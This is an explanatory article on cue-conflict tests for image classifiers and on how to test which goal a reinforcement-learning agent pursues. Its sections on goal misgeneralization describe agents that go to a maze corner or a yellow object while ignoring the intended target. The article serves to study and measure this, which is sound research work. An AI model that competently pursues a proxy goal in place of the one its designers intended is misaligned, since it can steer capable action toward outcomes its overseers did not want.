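# From testing which features a classifier uses to testing which goals an agent pursues

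## What a shortcut test on a classifier measures, and what changes with an agent

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as photographs into "cow" and "sheep". An agent is a program that acts over many steps, such as one that steers a character through a maze. Engineers usually train these programs instead of writing out their rules, and a trained program can do well for a reason nobody intended. For example, a classifier may identify cows by the grass they stand on, and an agent may learn to go to a particular place when its designers wanted it to fetch a particular object.

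Researchers have an established way to find out which feature a classifier uses. They make an input on which two features indicate different answers and see which answer the classifier gives. Whether this method also works for agents' goals depends on what it measures, and work from 2025 and 2026 has substantially corrected the earlier understanding of that.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not the feature the designer intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout and fell to random guessing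 once the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned where things were, not what they looked like. Nothing in the training pictures counted against that rule, since location and shape gave the same answer every time. (So did counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller.)

The same paper describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Researchers draw an ordinary test set from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut works there too and the test cannot reveal it.

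*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it), and reserves "shortcut" for the feature that is more available and less predictive. This definition helps explain why networks learn shortcuts, but it excludes the stars and moons example, where location predicted the label exactly as well as shape did. The broader definition covers both cases, but it depends on the designer's intention, so the same feature can be a shortcut in one project and what the designer wants the network to learn in another.

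### The cue-conflict test

A cue-conflict test presents an input in which two features call for different responses, so the response shows which feature the system uses. Experimental psychologists had long used such tests on people when *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made them famous in machine learning. The paper studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It tested whether these networks recognise a cat by its shape or by its texture, the repeating pattern of its surface.

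One could try to answer that by removing a cue. The team tested the networks on silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But they might have failed only because such pictures look nothing like photographs. So the team built images that kept both cues and roughly the statistics of natural pictures, but in which the two cues pointed to different classes.

The team started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. They replaced any picture that at least one of the study's four networks misclassified. A style-transfer program, which redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another, then combined the objects and textures into images such as a cat covered in elephant skin. The team made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture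 category, or 1,280 in total. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category and so did not conflict.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither cue and told them "there is no right or wrong answer". The networks classified the same images. The score is the shape bias:

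shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of answers that match the shape category, and n_t is the number that match the texture category. Answers that match neither are not counted.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that matched either the shape or the texture. VGG-16 did so in 17.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1%, GoogLeNet in 31.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. The team then trained a new ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. This network chose the shape in 81% of such decisions. The bias towards texture therefore came from the training data, not the design of the network. All of these networks are now outdated, but the procedure became standard.

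Unlike most other shortcut tests, such as worst-group accuracy (a classifier's accuracy on the subgroup of inputs it handles worst), the cue-conflict test needs no correct answer for its test images. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set as a group of small expert edits to one test example, most of which change the correct answer. A model passes only if it gets every edited version right. Passing proves little, because nobody can label every input near the original, but failing shows that the model's rule is wrong near that example.

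### What later work found wrong with it

The first complaint is that the two cues are not cleanly separate. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, observed that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches the texture category may not depend on texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested the separation statistically. If style transfer preserved shape faithfully, the categories that networks recognise well from the shape cue should also be the ones they recognise well from silhouettes and edge drawings. The ranking of categories on the shape cue matched the ranking on edge drawings but hardly matched the one on silhouettes, and success on the texture cue also correlated with the shape measures. When Kim and colleagues asked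 people to name the texture in the original images, agreement between them was low (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for shape.

The cues also differ in strength, because style transfer spreads the texture over the entire picture, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) kept one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fixed and edited the test images. They blanked out the background and then shrank the object, which removes texture faster than it removes outline.

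| Test images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Background blanked | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Background blanked, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| Background blanked, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

The same network is thus "texture-biased" or strongly "shape-biased" depending on how much of each cue the tester includes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the background texture for 86 vision models and found that shape bias rose consistently and substantially.

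The third problem is that shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue, which made up about a third of the network's answers on the original images (right-hand column of the table). In an extreme case given by Kim and colleagues, a model that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. A rise in shape bias may mean that a model has become better at recognising shape, or only that it has become worse at recognising texture.

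The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the tester allows. When Kim and colleagues allowed ImageNet-trained CNNs to choose any of their labels, the networks chose the shape label for 4% of the standard images and the texture label for 21%, on average. When the choice was restricted to a preselected set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. The formula gives a shape bias of 16% for the first pair of figures and 40% for the second.

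Several groups have proposed replacements. Kim and colleagues built cleaner images and scored each cue separately, by how high the correct label ranks among all the labels. ResNet-50 does not lean towards texture on these images, with a texture preference of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the old ones. Doshi and colleagues avoid the conflict between cues by generating pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, arranged one way to look like a wolf and another way to look like an elephant. A model scores only if it names both correctly, and weakening texture cannot raise that score. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored 24% and 78%, and three training methods known to raise shape bias barely changed the score.

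Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is suppressed. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images were smoothed to remove texture, but only 28% when they were cut into a fine grid of patches and shuffled to destroy local shape. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. This is a fair challenge to the older claim, though their comparison has a version of the same imbalance. By their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling left under a fifth of the shape. The network may look more dependent on shape partly because the test removed more shape than texture.

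The test still works well. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. The paper used seven kinds of conflict, including left half against right half, foreground against background, and a depicted object against a word printed over it. Every category appeared equally often in every cue. The models typically named one of the cues in well over 90% of cases, so the ratio leaves out few answers. A second measure, how evenly a model spreads its probability over the cues, distinguishes a near tie from a firm choice.

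They also varied the wording of the question. Gemma-4-12B went with the printed word 6.6% of the time when asked neutrally which option best described the image, and 98.7% of the time when told to go by the text. But no wording made much difference to which colour channel it went by. For some cues, then, the measured preference depends on the instructions as well as the model.

A cue-conflict test measures how strongly a system favors one cue over another, given the cue strengths and instructions the tester chose. It does not measure how well the system can use either cue, or how much it depends on one when the cues don't conflict. The same limits apply to tests on agents.

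### Agents, in one small maze

One example of an agent is a mouse in a maze that contains a piece of cheese. A state is the complete situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the mouse, the cheese and the walls. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here a step up, down, left or right. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, often with probabilities, such as going up nine times in ten at a certain junction. A run is one attempt from start to end, and a trajectory is the record of the run's states, actions and rewards in order. An environment variant, which many papers call a level, is one particular layout of walls and cheese.

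The rewards come from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, that number depends on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it arrives in. Suppose the step that reaches the cheese earns 1 and every other step earns 0. The return is the total reward of a run, usually with later rewards counted for less:

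G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its 20th step gets a return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83. If it takes 40 steps, it gets about 0.68, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to raise the return. Researchers use a reward function to represent a goal formally because it ranks what an agent might do from better to worse.

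Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes of this kind. The walls differed between mazes, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. Then they put the cheese in random places. The agent ignored it and navigated competently to the upper right corner.

This is called goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Here the intended goal was the cheese, and the corner was a proxy goal, meaning one that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training. The reward function was not at fault, since it gave reward only for cheese. For this reason, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture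 what the designers want.

The word "competently" in the definition separates pursuing the wrong goal from losing an ability. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of ability. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected so many penalties that it scored well below what it would have by standing still. Langosco and colleagues' general worry about this contrast is that an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a capable one can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

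Langosco and colleagues point out that this resembles a shortcut. The corner corresponds to location in the pictures of stars and moons, and the cheese corresponds to shape. But "goal" is a looser word than "feature". Shah and colleagues define an agent as having a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing the corresponding task well. The agent doesn't have to represent the goal internally, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. For example, the mouse may be heading for the corner, or it may be going up and right wherever the walls allow.

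### Four conditions

Moving the cheese away from the corner is a kind of cue-conflict test, and the result is easy to interpret in a small maze. It is harder to interpret in richer environments, because the test on images relies on four conditions that an agent does not meet.

In a shortcut test on a classifier, the tester chooses every input, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they selected the images that each network and person would see. A tester has less control over an agent's inputs, because the agent's moves determine which parts of the maze it reaches.

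Each cue also implies one answer to that input, "cat" for the outline and "elephant" for the skin. At a junction in the maze, however, the same step up may lead toward both the cheese and the corner, or two different steps may be equally good ways to reach one of them.

The trials in a classifier test are independent because the network's answer to one image has no effect on the next image. During an agent's run, every step affects the ones after it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that problems of this kind therefore violate the usual statistical assumption of independent examples.

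An agent's action may also be a step towards a further goal, unlike a classifier's output of "elephant". For example, a mouse may head for the corner because the only open path to the cheese runs through it.

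## Writing down the candidate goals and finding environments that separate them

A shortcut in an image classifier can be written as a one-line rule: if the skin is an elephant's, answer "elephant". A goal does not translate into outputs so directly. A mouse that is after the cheese may go up at a junction in one maze and down at a similar junction in another, depending on the walls and the cheese's location. In both mazes, the goal ranks whole runs the same way, with runs that reach the cheese sooner ranked higher. Finding the best action at a junction therefore requires working out which runs can follow each action.

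A reward function is a compact way to write such a ranking. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's 2000 argument that a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a policy does. For example, "1 for reaching the cheese" covers every maze, whereas a policy has to list an action for every position in each maze.

Some evidence suggests that trained agents fit this kind of description. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to fetch particular coloured shapes and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences.

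### How much behaviour says about a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Its basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds.

Representational unidentifiability comes from the way one writes rewards down. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No test can tell such functions apart, but none needs to, because the incentives are the same. Adding a constant is harmless only because runs in this model never end. If a run stopped at the cheese, a bonus of 1 on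 every step would make it best for the mouse to stay away from the cheese. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward function in this category, since it makes every policy optimal and so no behaviour can rule it out.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions really differ but the environments shown so far don't separate them. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small grid takes the shortest path to a cell x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another cell, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit every step, but adding walls can distinguish between them. In one layout, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which limits how much less y can be worth.

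The mouse that learned to go to the corner is an example of this second kind, because the same routes led to both the cheese and the corner during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

### How many environments it takes

A tester who can choose environments freely needs only a few to remove experimental unidentifiability. Suppose there are d states, and the tester wants to know each state's reward to within ε, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. Amin and Singh prove that on the order of log(d/ε) environments are enough.

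Their method uses binary searches. To find the best state, the tester sorts the states into pairs and builds one environment in which the agent can only stay in its current state or switch to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is worth at least as much as the other, which halves the number of contenders. About log₂ d such environments leave a single best state, and the same number again finds the worst. In each remaining state, the tester then offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The tester repeatedly halves the range of α to approach the value at which the agent is indifferent, where the state's reward is 1 − α. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 20 environments in total.

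The assumptions are strong. The agent must act optimally in every environment. Its reward function must stay the same throughout, depend only on the state, and give at least two states different rewards. The tester must see the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never visits, and must be able to make any action lead to any state. This last assumption fails in a real maze, where no arrangement of walls lets a mouse move from a bottom corner to a top one in one step.

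Amin and Singh therefore also simulated a tester who can only build walls. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error on any cell was above 5, even for the best of the many mazes and settings they tried. They then let the tester choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. After 25 mazes the largest error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The simulated agent was still optimal and its policy fully visible, so a tester of a real agent should expect to need more mazes.

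Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed one of these requirements, so the tester only needs to know how much time the agent spends in each state. They also let the tester add rewards of known size, which reduces the number of tasks to the order of log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. This suits a human subject, who can respond to a bonus, better than a trained maze agent, which has no input for one. The guarantee no longer holds when someone else chooses the tasks, since the same task may come up every time.

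*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) needs only two environments because it assumes a different kind of agent, one that is entropy-regularised, meaning that it gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. This agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies show how much better one action is than another, whereas a strictly optimal agent's choices show only which action is best.

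Even so, one environment is not enough. Take any observed policy π, and choose any function v that gives a number to each state. The following reward function then produces exactly that policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the strength of the bonus for randomness, γ is the discount factor, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum is over all states s′. The function v turns out to be the value of each state, the return the agent can expect from there on, including the bonus. So the tester cannot tell whether the agent takes a step because the step itself is rewarding or because of where it leads.

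Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A maze with 100 cells and four actions has 400 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the four actions in each cell sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and 100 of the rewards could still take any value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) still gives this as the limit of what one can learn from expert behaviour in a single environment.

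The freedom goes away if the tester sees policies for the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward function is then fixed up to a constant. Two environments are sufficiently different if no pair of non-constant adjustments to v, one for each environment, changes the rewards in the same way. A tester can't alter the discount factor of a trained agent, so in practice they have to vary the environments. Two environments that barely satisfy the condition are of little use, because small errors in the estimated frequencies become large errors in the inferred rewards.

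More data from one layout may not separate the candidate goals. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that ambiguity can remain in one environment even with unlimited feedback of several kinds, including comparisons between whole runs. The layout limits which runs are possible, and so which differences between runs the agent or its teacher can respond to. If no run in a maze can cross a grey cell, for instance, no data from that maze shows what a grey cell is worth.

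Larian and colleagues also measured how much choosing environments well helps. They generated 50 small grids with the same underlying reward, set ten aside for testing, and repeatedly picked the grid that added the most new constraints on the reward. With demonstrations as the feedback, this method used 4.3 grids on average, and the inferred reward led to optimal behaviour in the ten test grids. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random used 5.2 grids and did clearly worse. However, the program that picked the grids knew the true reward, which someone testing an agent does not, so the result shows how few environments can be enough but not how easily a tester would find them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with the harder case, in which the reward is unknown and each new environment has to be chosen based on the demonstrations so far.

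Testing goals usually requires much less than this. The tester has a short list of candidates, perhaps only the intended goal and one proxy, and needs a variant in which they lead to different behaviour.

### Distinguishing variants

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define such variants exactly, as part of their work on training agents in the variants where the agents do worst. They specify each goal as a reward function, separate from the environment, so one can compare several goals in the same maze. For a given variant, let V_I(π) be the expected return of policy π under the intended goal, and V_P(π) its expected return under the proxy goal.

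- A variant is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises V_P also maximises V_I. Pursuing the proxy perfectly then costs nothing by the intended goal.
- A variant is C-distinguishing if some policy that maximises V_P has V_I(π) < max V_I − C. That policy is perfect by the proxy goal and falls short by more than C by the intended one.

If C is 0, every variant belongs to one class or the other. If C is larger, some variants fall in between, because pursuing the proxy in them causes some loss, but never more than C.

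These definitions depend on how much an agent that pursues the proxy loses, as measured by the intended goal, and not on the reverse loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose this asymmetry because they are interested in training. In a non-distinguishing variant, the training reward gives an agent no reason to stop pursuing the proxy, however long training lasts. In a distinguishing variant, the reward penalises at least some policies that pursue the proxy. An agent that pursues the intended goal at the proxy's expense is doing what its designers want, so training has nothing to correct.

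### A corridor of five cells

A five-cell corridor is small enough to work all this out by hand. The cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the agent starts in cell 3. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays. A run always lasts ten steps, even if the agent reaches the coin sooner. The intended goal, "reach the coin", gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent enters the coin's cell. The proxy goal, "reach the right end", gives a reward of 1 the first time it enters cell 5. The discount factor is 0.9.

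| Coin in cell | Best way to the coin | Best way to the right end | Best possible return for the coin | Return for the coin if the agent pursues the right end optimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right, right | right, right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | right | right, right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | left, left | right, right | 0.90 | between 0 and 0.59 |

With the coin in cell 5, the two goals call for the same two steps. This is the training situation, and it is non-distinguishing.

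Moving the coin to cell 4 changes how the corridor looks, but an agent heading for the right end still picks up the coin as early as possible. Every policy that is optimal for the right end is therefore also optimal for the coin, so this variant is non-distinguishing too.

With the coin in cell 1, behind the agent, the two goals require different first steps, so the first step shows which one the agent is pursuing. An agent that goes to the right end first can get back to the coin on its sixth step at the earliest, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It may never go back, since doing so doesn't serve the proxy goal. The variant is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

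Moving the cue in an environment therefore separates two goals only if the best runs for each goal conflict, and the tester has to work out what those runs are. Images are simpler. When Geirhos and colleagues put elephant skin on a cat, the image contained a conflict immediately, because the two cues belonged to different categories. Finding the best runs is easy in small mazes, where a standard algorithm finds the shortest paths. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use one to compute the best possible return in each maze. But they classify the mazes just by checking whether the cheese is away from the corner, which they call only approximately correct. One exception is a maze in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese. Every policy is then equally good by the intended goal, so the maze can't separate the goals no matter where the cheese is.

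The middle row of the table also shows that a variant that is useless in training can still be useful in a test. With the coin in cell 4, an agent that pursues only the coin has nothing more to gain after its first step. If it stops there, the tester learns that it is not pursuing the right end. If it walks on to cell 5, it may be pursuing either goal. If the right end were the intended goal and the coin the proxy, the same corridor would count as distinguishing.

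These classifications depend on details of the set-up that are easy to overlook. Suppose the run ended when the agent touched the coin. A coin in cell 4 would then block the way to the right end, so every policy would earn 0 by the proxy goal. All policies would therefore be optimal by that goal, even those that walk away from the coin, and the variant would count as distinguishing under the definition. But an agent that stepped onto the coin would still fit both goals. Without the discount, an agent could visit both ends of the corridor within ten steps, in either order, without losing any reward. With the coin in cell 1, its first step would then no longer reveal its goal.

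For testing, a stricter condition than the one for training makes more sense. Every policy that is optimal for one goal should score clearly below the best possible score for the other. The corridor with the coin in cell 1 meets this condition for both goals, since an agent that takes the best route to either target gets at most 0.59 for the other, where 0.90 was possible.

### When the true goal is not on the list

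So far the tester has only compared goals that somebody thought of. Suppose the agent in the corridor has learned a simpler rule, "step right whenever you can". With the coin in cell 1, it walks to cell 5, and a tester with two goals on the list concludes that it is pursuing the right end. No straight corridor can expose the mistake, because the rule and the goal produce the same behavior there. The tester would have to bend the corridor so that the way to the far end begins with a step left. An agent pursuing the end would take the detour, while one following the rule would stay against the wall.

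*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) studies the same problem in robots that infer what a person wants. The usual methods assume that one of the candidate goals is right and work out which is most probable, even if all of them are wrong. In one example, a woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot's candidate goals involve its distance from the table but not its distance from people. Her push also happens to change the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

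Their remedy relies on such a push being an inefficient way to lower the arm, since somebody who wanted it lower would push straight down. Bobu and colleagues score each push by comparing its effort with the least effort that would have produced the same change in a given feature. To test the score, they had 12 people correct a robot arm carrying a cup, each time aiming to change one of three features: its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Scores were significantly higher when the robot's list included the feature the person meant to change, and close to zero when it did not.

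By the same reasoning, an agent that looks inefficient under every candidate goal may be pursuing one that is not on the list, or a listed goal with false beliefs or poor planning. But an agent that looks efficient under a listed goal may still be pursuing an unlisted one. For example, the agent that always steps right is efficient at reaching the end of a straight corridor, and looks odd only when the corridor bends.

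Cao and colleagues' theorem suggests another check, which needs no list of candidate goals. If two environments differ enough, either one reward function, up to a constant, fits the agent's policies in both, or none does. If none does, the agent is not optimising a fixed reward in the way the theorem assumes. Although this check covers all reward functions, it still leaves out some goals, because a reward function can depend only on what the tester has included in the state. In Amin and Singh's mazes, the state is the agent's cell, and each cell keeps its reward while the walls change. If a coin moved from maze to maze and the agent followed it, the agent's reward function would seem to change every time. The tester would have to add the coin's position to the state before "reach the coin" could be a possible answer.

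## Giving the agent a choice between two objects

The easiest way to bring two candidate goals into conflict is to give each one its own object. Suppose an agent has trained in mazes where the reward was always a yellow line. It may have learned to go to yellow things or to line-shaped things, and either goal would lead it to the reward in every training maze. A tester can build mazes that contain a yellow gem and a red line, and record which one the agent reaches first. The best routes to the two objects differ in most such mazes, so the tester doesn't have to search for special layouts.

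This is the agent test most similar to the cue-conflict test on images. The tester builds each maze, each run produces one result, and one run has no effect on the next. The new difficulties arise because the agent has to find an object, get to it, and perhaps get past the other one.

The design comes from developmental psychology, where experimenters teach a child a made-up word for one object and then ask which of two other objects the word fits. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gave a version of this task to Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The network had to match each picture to either one with the same shape or one with the same colour. It chose the shape match for 68% of the pictures in one collection and 97% in another.

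Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, moved the choice into a simulated room. Their agent received a one-word instruction and had to walk up to one of two objects, which typically took about 60 small movements. In training, "dax" always meant a black pencil, and the agent met no other black objects and no other pencils. In the test, it had to find a dax in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. It had never seen a blue object or a fork, so each object had one familiar feature and one new one.

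An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words chose between objects by colour. Of the three vocabularies Hill and colleagues tried, only the one with 20 shape words and no colour words produced a clear preference for shape. They suggest that colour is easier to learn because it is directly present in the pixel values, while the network has to compute shape from them. They also suspect that Inception's preference for shape came from its training data, since ImageNet has far more categories based on shape than on colour.

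### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues ran the experiment with the yellow line. They placed the line at a random spot in each training maze, so the agent could not succeed by always going to the same place, as the mouse did by going to the corner. In the test mazes, the agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

If the designers wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralization. But the two objects were not equally easy to see, so the 89% may not measure a preference for colour over shape. The program shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at a sample of the shrunken pictures and found that the line had vanished from about half and the gem from about a fifth.

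Suppose an agent has no preference and goes to whichever object it can see, and that the two objects vanish independently. It sees both objects in 40% of mazes, only the gem in another 40%, and only the line in 10%. Among the mazes where it sees anything, it would go to the gem two-thirds of the time. That is well below 89%, so poor visibility could explain a good part of the result, but probably not all of it. The problem also affected training. An agent that often cannot see its target may learn a general search rule, such as following the left wall, alongside any attraction to yellow lines.

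Errors can also arise when an agent has to touch one object to reach the other. This can happen because the algorithm that generates these mazes leaves exactly one path between any two places. Langosco and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, but they don't describe excluding runs in which it had to touch the gem to reach the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment to remove these problems. They used small mazes of 5 by 5 cells, in which both objects stayed visible, and redrew the objects in pure colours (the original red line had a few yellow pixels). They also removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Each run ended when the agent touched either object. These mazes were much easier to learn, which cut the training time per agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes on one graphics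 processor and allowed the team to train over 1,000 agents.

### One training procedure, different preferences

The researchers began with 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the sequence of mazes it trains on. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference, though they were just as good at getting around the maze.

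When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had learned only to value yellow, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way a computer stores colour. The agent's picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. On a black background, which they used for a second set of 100 agents, each object is visible only in certain channels:

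| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. If an agent relies on green alone and is offered the gem and a red line, it sees only the gem and goes there, so it seems to prefer colour to shape. If it is offered the gem and a green line, it sees both and goes to the line, which looks like its training target, so it seems to prefer shape to colour. An agent that relies on red would give the opposite results.

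If this is right, the agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose the yellow gem over a red line. They mostly do, and the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the second. The tester's list included "yellow things" and "lines", but it was therefore missing "whatever is bright in the green channel", which explains more than half of the differences.

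The explanation is incomplete, though. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line, which is visible only in the red channel against a black background. They expected all of these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because in that channel the two objects differ only in shape. The agents split about evenly, and the paper doesn't explain why.

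Because agents differ between seeds, a tester can learn little about a training procedure from one agent it produced. Some behaviours are also very rare. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A tester who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 512.

More seeds do not make up for too few mazes or too few runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separately measures the variation due to training seeds, maps, and chance during evaluation runs for agents in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. It found that one commonly used verdict on the agents was mostly evaluation noise. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran each agent 1,000 times, so the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, and they tested all the agents in the same mazes. The large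 differences between their agents must therefore come from training.

### Correcting for objects touched on the way

Without dead ends, an agent never has to cross one object to reach the other, but it may still do so because the shortest route crosses that object. The incidental contact rate, q, is how often this happens.

To measure how often an agent reaches an object by accident, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put one in mazes with a yellow line and an object it could not see. It stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of runs. An agent that always heads for the gem would therefore reach the gem first only about 80% of the time, so they treat 80% as a full preference. Langosco and colleagues had earlier used the same idea in CoinRun, a platform game in which their agent had learned to run to the right-hand end instead of to the coin. They calculated how often an agent that ignored coins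 would miss the coin, allowing for accidental hits. Their agent missed it less often than that, so it may not have been ignoring the coin entirely.

The same measurement makes it possible to correct preferences that are less than complete. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent is really heading for object A, with B as its target in the rest. It reaches A first in two kinds of run: those where it heads for A and does not touch B on the way, and those where it heads for B and touches A by accident. So

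observed share for A = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + p(1 − 2q)

and therefore

p = (observed share − q) / (1 − 2q).

If q is 0.2 and the agent reaches A first in 62% of runs, p is 0.42/0.6, or 0.70. Accidental contact moves the observed share towards 50%, so preferences look weaker than they are, but it cannot make them look reversed as long as q is below one half.

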